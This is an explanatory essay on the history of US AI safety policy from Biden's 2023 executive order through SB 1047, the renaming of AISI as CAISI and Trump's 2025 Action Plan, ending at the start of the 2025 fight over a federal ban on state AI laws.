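Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No existing model had reached the 10^26 threshold. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Running at full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

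Advocates had asked for more than the order contained. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended the gift to RAND, had published a list of proposals in April 2023 that included licenses for frontier models. In September, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) asked a Senate subcommittee for six measures. The table compares them with the order and combines the two on gene synthesis.

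| What Alstott asked for | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Reporting, cybersecurity and customer checks for clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips | Required reports on clusters several times that size, and told Commerce to propose customer checks for foreign users of American cloud services |
| Mandatory security against theft for models above 10^26 operations | Required developers to report their security measures but set no minimum |
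| Independent assessment of frontier models, with unsafe ones held back | Required developers to report their own test results and gave no agency the power to hold a model back |
| A legal safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Created none in the reporting rules |
| Customer checks and screening for makers of synthetic genes | Made screening a condition of federal research money |

Advocates therefore got the government to pay attention and collect information from companies, but it had no power to stop a model's release. A company could report that its model was dangerous and release it the next day. The reporting requirement may still have encouraged companies to test more carefully, since few would want to send the government a bad result and then ignore it.

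RAND appears to have influenced section 4, given the matching threshold and the overlap in subjects, but it wasn't the only influence. Nevo pointed out that the leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to protect their model weights. Most of the order also had little to do with catastrophe. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, noted that concerns about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs appeared throughout it. Mercatus also objected that Biden had based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defense.

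In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, made the conservative case against RAND's part in the order. Cruz argued that the administration had pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts by calling them harmful misinformation. It had now put NIST, the federal standards agency, in charge of defining "safety" for AI, and Vice President Kamala Harris had named misinformation among AI's threats. He concluded that officials could decide what AI models may say before most people had used them. RAND had taken federal contracts to study misinformation. Matheny also sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, one of the established companies that Cruz thought the order would protect from competitors.

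Cruz was right that "safety" had no fixed meaning and that a future official could stretch it, but Section 4.2 was much narrower than he suggested. Its tests concerned biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", and only the last is even loosely related to speech. Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered most of the same subjects but did not include all the powers Alstott recommended. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

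### The AI Safety Institute

The order told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models but didn't explicitly create a new office. Harris announced AISI in London on November 1, 2023, the week the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The new institute took on much of the work in the order. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than Open Philanthropy had given RAND in a year.

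Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. In April the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had done influential research at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit that developed tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. He had also estimated a 50% chance of doom once AI systems reach human level. Few people had more experience of testing frontier models, but The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented his appointment as proof that a fringe movement had captured the government. Few people were qualified for such jobs, and many of them had come through the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

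### Did advocates look Democratic because Democrats held office?

Many advocates attribute their Democratic image to timing. ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in late 2022, when Biden was president, and anyone who wanted federal action had to work with his staff. There is good evidence for this explanation. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm under both Barack Obama and Trump. Muehlhauser took positions that are not typically progressive in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, writing that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation.

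Republicans were also interested in the risks of AI, which counts against the idea that advocates were working for the Democratic Party. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* notes that Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023 and that Mitt Romney and several colleagues proposed a framework for extreme AI risks in April 2024. Trump called AI "the most dangerous thing out there".

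Timing is only part of the explanation. Moskovitz and Tuna supported Democrats whether or not Trump was president. Alstott and Matheny knew their former colleagues in Biden's White House far better than they knew most Republicans. An executive order also needs no votes from the other party. Conservatives might have seen Section 4.2 quite differently if it had been a bill sponsored by Romney, separate from the provisions on discrimination, but Congress was moving slowly and many advocates thought they had little time.

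In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China, Kalish puts more weight on rivalry between the two countries. On this account, advocates were always going to lose influence once officials decided that slowing down might give China an advantage. That helps to explain why their influence was fragile, but not why people called them Democrats, since politicians in both parties worry about China.

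If a second Trump administration had begun in 2021, the fellows and researchers would probably have tried to work with it, but their funders' campaign money would still have gone mainly to Democrats. Opponents noticed that money. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing" in the first sentence of its article on Politico's story about fellows in the offices of both parties.

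## 2024: a California bill, technology investors and Trump's election

The biggest fight over AI safety in 2024 was mostly among California Democrats. A Democratic state senator wrote a bill to make AI companies guard against catastrophe, prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. Nationally, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors endorsed Donald Trump, partly because of that order.

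### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The computing power also had to cost more than $100 million, which left out nearly all startups. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which meant:

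- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety of similar severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere didn't count.

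Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and publish a safety plan, with trade secrets removed. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, as Jeff Alstott of RAND had asked Congress to require.

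The bill went further than the reporting rules in Biden's order by prohibiting a release that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. But it didn't create a license, so no official would have approved models in advance. The developer would have judged the risk, and the attorney general could have sued if that judgment was wrong.

The main fine was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. The fine applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations by developers, the attorney general could mostly only ask a court to order compliance or award damages.

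### Supporters and opponents

SB 1047 had three sponsors, as Californians call the outside groups that promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of an AI safety nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. Encode Justice is a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that works on economic inequality. On the day of the veto, the three issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Economic Security California Action's argument for the bill had little to do with existential risk. In its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold big technology companies accountable.

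Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would turn the large companies' existing promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This was probably the supporters' best argument. Voluntary promises are least reliable when competition is fiercest, because a company that keeps its promise to test its models carefully can lose ground to a rival that doesn't.

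Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported the bill. Musk said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, even though it would have covered his company, xAI. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, told Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Legislators amended the bill at least five times between June and late August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

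OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules about national security should come from the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the industry's global hub (CalChamber (2024)). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thought the bill was well-intentioned but ill-informed, and several other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it.

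Many opponents cared most about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer still controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. But before publishing the weights, a developer would have had to consider what other people might do with modified copies, unless those people spent enough on retraining to become the responsible developers themselves. People can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing its largest models, which would have hurt the startups and universities that build on them.

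Supporters could reply that a developer shouldn't publish a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how likely such a model was. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said such proposals broke with 30 to 40 years of technology policy (Fortune, 2024). The computer scientist Dawn Song worried about rushed measures and about how badly the fight had split AI researchers.

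The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to a reference entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. All four of its legislative authors were Democrats, but that is weak evidence of partisanship because Democrats had large majorities in both houses. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

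### Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

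Newsom was right about small models. Biden's order had a lower threshold for biological models, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But this is a reason to add some small models to the bill, not to exempt the largest. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom's second objection makes sense for discrimination in hiring or lending, where the danger depends on how an employer or bank uses the system. It works less well for weapons, because a person who wants to build one can use an ordinary chatbot and won't reveal the purpose.

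Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He cited the work of AISI, the federal testing institute, as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted. Five weeks later, Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to cancel the executive order behind much of that work.

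### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in a podcast on July 16, 2024. *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presented the endorsement as a comparison of the candidates' policies on "Little Tech", the pair's name for startups. Musk had just endorsed Trump too, but Andreessen's choice was more surprising because he had supported the Democratic candidate for president in 1996, 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2016. He gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, published by The Free Press. He was a small investor in that outlet.

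The two men gave three main reasons, which Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, set out:

- **Taxes.** The Biden administration had proposed a 25% tax on the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million. Founders whose companies rose in value would have had to sell shares to pay tax on money they hadn't received. Andreessen called this "the final straw".
- **AI.** Andreessen said that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies with the government's protection.
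- **Cryptocurrency.** They accused financial regulators of trying to crush the industry by going beyond the law.

The investors who moved toward Trump seemed to take cryptocurrency most personally, according to Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024). Hetzner pointed out that fraud by Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous donor, had helped bring on the scrutiny they resented, so his downfall also contributed to the quarrel that pushed them toward Trump. Many other investors disagreed with them, and some organized as VCs for Kamala.

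The argument about a cartel deserves to be taken seriously, because complying with a regulation often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license powerful models. Regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes the rules for its own benefit, usually happens this way. But Biden's order was a poor example, because it didn't limit who could own a large computing cluster, and no startup was close to its threshold for models.

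Andreessen also described meetings with Biden officials in the spring of 2024, and his account became more dramatic over time. In July he said officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had done with nuclear physics. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the investors as also saying on the podcast that the White House thought startups wouldn't be important and only a few companies would be able to field big models.

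After the election, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that these were "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said officials planned to let two or three companies dominate AI and to control them completely. He said they told him not to bother starting AI companies because the government wouldn't let them succeed. When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" He told the journalist Bari Weiss much the same story in December.

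None of the officials seems to have publicly denied Andreessen's account at the time. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), nobody knew exactly whom he had met or how they remembered the meeting. TechCrunch reported that Altman disputed the account, saying he had been in a room with administration officials and other companies and had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI. Altman wasn't describing the same meeting, and his company would have benefited from such a plan. But technology executives were trying to win Trump's favor that month, so he had little reason to defend Biden.

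Andreessen may well have heard something close to what he described in July. Many people in the industry then expected the cost of training to drive out all but a few companies, and an official who said so could have sounded threatening to someone who invests in startups. But predicting that startups will fail is different from planning to stop them. The administration's policies also don't fit a plan to reserve AI for two or three firms, since the Commerce Department recommended against restricting open models in July 2024.

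Whatever officials really said, David Sacks revived the story in March 2026 to attack Anthropic's ties to the Biden administration, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet.

### The Republican platform

Before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump said he would cancel it on his first day and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In its platform of July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) pledged to repeal "Joe Biden’s dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It said Republicans would instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

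GZERO Media noted that the Republican platform didn't explain how Biden's AI order caused harm or what a policy based on free speech would involve, and that Trump didn't mention AI in his convention speech. The platform's phrase "leftwing ideas" probably referred to the order's provisions on discrimination and misinformation, which conservatives had criticized since 2023. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, instead called the promise to repeal the order an unsurprising backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law "by executive decree".

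Neither explanation depends on thinking that catastrophic risks are imaginary. A Republican could have repealed the whole order and then restored its reporting rules for frontier models in a separate bill. The platform neither proposed nor ruled out such a bill. AI had not become a top concern for voters, according to Fortune (2024).

### Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On November 21, 2024, Ted Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has EA ties, had broken the law by failing to register as a foreign agent. GovAI is a British nonprofit that began at Oxford and studies how governments should handle advanced AI. Cruz had already attacked RAND, which also has EA ties, for its part in Biden's order.

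The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published Cruz's letter. GovAI was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, timed to follow a meeting of safety institutes from several countries. GovAI's staff had lobbied in Washington and spoken at a Senate forum, and it had sent comments to federal agencies. It belonged to a consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute, whose parent agency had cited GovAI several times in draft guidance on the misuse of AI. Cruz also objected that the Biden administration had agreed with Britain to align the two countries' methods for testing models and hadn't given Congress a copy of the agreement.

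Congress has good reason to ask for that agreement, and Americans can reasonably want to know when a group run from abroad is trying to shape their laws. Cruz's legal case was less convincing. The law requires an agent to register when it does political work for a foreign principal. Cruz described GovAI as the principal and didn't identify anyone else whose orders it was following. His best option was probably to treat its American branch, which he called a shell, as an agent of the British parent.

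Cruz also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. But the conference he was complaining about concerned severe risks from the most advanced models. As in his letter to RAND, he treated AI safety as a cover for censorship, this time citing experts who had listed disinformation and bias among AI's dangers. He warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) that copying Europe would put the United States behind China. GovAI responded that it was aware of his request.

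The letter mattered more for its timing than for its legal argument. Republicans had just won the Senate, and Cruz was about to take over the committee that would handle most AI legislation.

### The transition

On December 5, Trump named David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, had raised money for the campaign. The combined title suited the investors who had complained about both subjects. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior policy adviser (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen had no government job, but he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, according to The Free Press.

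AI safety advocates expected to lose Biden's order but had some hope for what would follow, mostly because of Musk. He had warned about AI for a decade, and he had supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, said in November that Musk might persuade Trump to adopt tougher standards. Fortune called federal policy uncertain for the same reason. But Trump had asked Musk to cut government spending, and he put Sacks in charge of AI policy.

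By then the parties were clearly divided over Biden's order, but much less over the dangers that had led to its rules on frontier models. Two Republican senators, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, had joined Democrats in sponsoring a bill to give AISI a permanent basis in law. Effective altruism had hardly entered the argument, and neither the platform nor Cruz's letter about GovAI mentioned it.

The sharper division was inside the technology industry, between people who wanted legal limits on frontier AI and people who thought such limits would destroy startups. Both camps had included many Democrats. When some of the leading opponents of regulation joined Trump and he won, they gained more influence over federal policy than its supporters had. Supporters of regulation also had little protection from a hostile president, because Congress ended its session without passing the AISI bill and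 the institute could therefore lose its mission without a vote.

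## 2025: what the Trump administration repealed, renamed and kept

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ended the reporting rules that Joe Biden had imposed on AI companies but kept the federal office that tests their models. His administration renamed the office in June and gave it a narrower list of risks to study. In July the administration endorsed several kinds of research that AI safety advocates had wanted for years. It did not restore any general requirement that companies test their models or report the results.

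### The repeal of Biden's order

On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He justified the whole list in two short paragraphs about diversity programs, immigration, climate policy and inflation. He didn't mention AI in them, so he didn't explain that day why the government would stop asking companies for their test results.

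The repeal removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on training plans, security and red-team tests. It didn't automatically undo what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told his advisers to identify any of those actions that might conflict with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind them. Trump also ordered changes to Biden's guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave David Sacks and other advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias" but did not mention catastrophic risks.

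Some of Biden's AI policy survived. Neither of Trump's orders mentioned AISI, the testing institute. Biden had set out the institute's tasks in a national security memorandum in October 2024. Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda rather than revoking this one immediately. Biden had also signed an order on building AI infrastructure less than a week before leaving office. Trump left it in force until July 23, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, then replaced it with his own order on data centers.

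### Vance in Paris

The administration first explained its thinking at length on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the other governments that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that regulation would stay light, and that AI would be free from political bias and make workers more productive without replacing them.

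Vance also said he didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) noted this approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, published on a conservative news site. Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop hostile governments from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. But he didn't discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system, which is what many AI safety researchers fear most.

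Vance's best argument was that the most aggressive demands for regulation often came from companies that already dominated the market. He said officials should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company requesting it. He gave the example of Europe's privacy law, which he said had cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument when he endorsed Trump, and Vance borrowed his phrase "little tech".

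Officials should ask Vance's question, but the answer isn't always the one he expected. Sam Altman, for instance, asked Congress to require licenses, but OpenAI then opposed California's SB 1047. A large company can favor regulation in general because doing so makes it look responsible, and then fight any rule that would cost it money.

The speech ended the American government's promotion of international cooperation on AI safety, though it changed no law. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit, but the United States refused, according to PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*. Britain also refused, partly because its government thought the text did too little about national security, so a refusal wasn't necessarily a rejection of safety. Free-market groups in the United States were delighted by the speech.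 The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting "precautionary" regulation, which restricts a technology before anyone has proved it harmful.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

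AISI had never had the power to restrict anyone, and it could test companies' models only with their consent. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release, FedScoop reported. In his statement, Lutnick kept testing voluntary and left the office inside NIST.

The list of tasks did change. The table compares Lutnick's statement with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Biden gave AISI its most detailed instructions. The entry on AISI's work with other governments comes from NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024).

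| Task | AISI under Biden | CAISI under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with AI companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for voluntary testing and joint research |
| When to test | Before and after release | Not specified |
| Weapons and hacking | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The same three, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| AI acting on its own | Whether models can carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models | Not listed |
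| Civil rights | Privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression, where appropriate | Not listed |
| Advice to developers | How to measure and manage dangers, including the use of AI to harass or impersonate people | How to measure and improve security |
| Foreign AI systems | Not listed | Their capabilities, their possible backdoors and their use for foreign influence |
| Other governments | Cooperation through a network of safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

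CAISI may have kept some tasks that Lutnick didn't mention, because a press release is less thorough than a presidential memorandum. His three demonstrable risks were also only examples, so its work could cover others. But "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a testing office, because demonstrating a danger usually requires testing for it first. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want the government to look for early signs in the laboratory, while the evidence is still uncertain. Lutnick did ask CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the systems of foreign adversaries.

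Leaving out civil rights probably helped the office survive, because Ted Cruz and other conservatives would find it harder to accuse an office of policing speech when it studies hacking and biological weapons. Britain's Labour government had made a similar change in February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech.

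Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed what MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote the day after the announcement that the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards, but he found it contradictory to promise both security standards and freedom from them. A month later he was more pessimistic, describing a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

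MacKenzie seems right about the tests, and Carvao seems right about their purpose. CAISI would look for most of the same dangers as AISI, but its international job was now to defend American companies from foreign regulators. MacKenzie also had a tactical reason to be cheerful, because describing a Republican reform as bipartisan continuity makes it easier for Republicans to keep funding the office.

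### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on July 23, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan set goals for agencies but had no binding force, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) notes.

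Much of the plan was deregulation. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump's advisers proposed to:

- find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI;
- review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden;
- remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's guide to managing AI risks;
- consider giving less AI money to states with burdensome AI laws, a milder step than the ban on such laws that some Republicans wanted.

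But the same document asked agencies to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", a much broader task than studying demonstrable risks. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, the plan recommended that the government prioritize research on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness (making them withstand attacks). It also recommended a national network for evaluating AI systems. CAISI would lead work on whether frontier models could help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

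Parts of the plan continued Biden's policies. Like Biden, the administration wanted institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic genes from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, so that nobody could order the ingredients of a biological weapon. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, and for new controls on parts of the machines that make them.

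AI safety advocates had reasons to be pleased with the plan. It included, in some form, chip controls, a system for reporting AI incidents, and public money for research on interpretability and evaluations, all of which were on the list of policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Anthropic publicly praised the plan. The research on control mattered most, because it restored to federal policy a concern that Lutnick had left out in June.

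The plan included little from the other half of Muehlhauser's list, which would have put obligations on companies. It didn't require licenses, independent tests or minimum security for model weights. The White House was willing to study whether AI could escape human control, but a company could still release a model that failed every test. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, predicted at least some new national security rules that could also address several safety concerns.

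Advocates also had a reason to worry about the plan's support for open models, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, even if a later test finds a danger. The White House argued that startups and researchers need models they can download and modify, and that the world should build on American models instead of Chinese ones. It left developers to decide whether to release their models.

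### The order against "woke AI"

On the day he released the plan, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only large language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". He signed two other orders that day, one to promote exports of American AI and one to speed up permits for data centers.

Conservatives had a real grievance. In Paris, Vance had cited image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers in the First World War as women. The mistakes were silly, but they showed that a company could build its social views into a product that millions of people use to learn about the world. A government that buys such a product can reasonably ask for accurate answers.

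It is hard to decide what counts as neutral, so Trump's officials could use "neutrality" to control what AI models may say, just as Cruz had feared Biden's officials would use "safety". The order applied only to federal purchases, but a company may not want to train a separate model for the government, so the order could change the answers everyone gets.

The neutrality requirement was fairly light in practice. According to the House committee's paper, developers could meet it by disclosing some information about a model, such as evaluation results. Safety advocates had long asked for similar disclosures about dangerous capabilities. The administration was therefore willing to demand transparency from AI companies about a risk its supporters cared about.

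### The argument about China and growth

The administration's case against regulation rested mainly on competition with China. The White House argued in its plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain large economic and military advantages. By this reasoning, American safety rules would restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. If China took the lead as a result, an authoritarian government would have the most powerful AI systems, and the dangers that worried the rules' supporters would remain.

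Sacks applied this argument to public opinion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He feared a "fit of pessimism" and thought the country could lose the AI race if states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He cited research in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

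The survey doesn't support his conclusion very well, because Chinese people are optimistic about AI in a country that regulates it quite heavily and requires companies to submit many public chatbots for government review. The race with China is a better argument, but its strength depends on the rule. A license that delayed every new model by a year could give China the lead, while sending the government test results that a company already has would take very little time. If Chinese spies steal an American model's weights, the American lead disappears anyway, which is a reason to require better security.

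The second part of the case was about growth. The White House expected AI to bring "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", with new drugs, materials and sources of energy. On this view, caution also leads to deaths, because some patients will die waiting for a treatment that AI could have found sooner. An essay in UnHerd, a British online magazine, traced much of this thinking to the history of nuclear power. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, believe that exaggerated fears led to crippling regulation of nuclear plants, and that effective altruists would cripple AI in the same way.

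People rarely notice the benefits they lose to regulation, so the nuclear comparison is a useful warning. It is strongest as an argument against strict licensing, which nuclear plants face. It is weak evidence on whether fears about AI are exaggerated. Dario Amodei, who also expects AI to cure diseases and speed up growth, said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with leaving AI companies to govern themselves. Some Republicans also had doubts, and Bove noted that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted more limits on data centers.

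### Who lost access

Much of the safety advocates' loss of access was ordinary turnover. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, left with him, as they would have under any Republican president. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of AISI, resigned in February and later joined Anthropic. AISI sent nobody to the Paris summit. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including those on an AI safety board that Biden's order had created. Amodei lost his seat, but Altman and other technology executives lost theirs too, so the dismissals weren't aimed at people who worried about catastrophe.

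The new officials mostly knew different people. The UnHerd essay, published in April 2025, described accelerationist investors and companies as the strongest influence on the White House. It reported that the largest technology companies had spent a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. It described effective altruists as now "an afterthought". The writer clearly disliked the accelerationists, but this assessment fits the appointments and policies of those months.

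Advocates could still appeal to the administration on national security grounds. The essay described a group of "China hawks" around Mike Waltz, Trump's first national security adviser, who saw AI as the main front in a new cold war. Some wanted to win by speeding up American companies and others by holding China back. The more an official feared AI itself, the more the second approach appealed, because it could preserve the American lead without requiring American companies to hurry. Officials who took this view also had reasons to support rigorous tests of AI models and tight security for their weights. Amodei publicly supported export controls on chips, and in April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

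This access was fragile. Waltz lost his job at the start of May. In July, the same month the White House called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, the administration told Nvidia that it could sell the H20 to China again. Companies that wanted the opposite policy from the advocates could also appeal to the administration's goal of beating China. Nvidia had argued that American dominance depends on the whole world, including China, using American chips.

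## From May 2025: conservative opposition to a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Donald Trump's budget bill. Large technology companies and several of Trump's senior officials supported the ban, but many conservatives fought it, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. AI safety advocates helped defeat the ban, but most of their conservative allies worried about children, jobs and the power of technology companies rather than human extinction. Republicans have tried several times since to override state AI laws, but by December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a bill that does so.

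### The case for the ban

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed a ban on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). The House version covered state rules on AI models and automated decision-making. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that it would have halted more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures.

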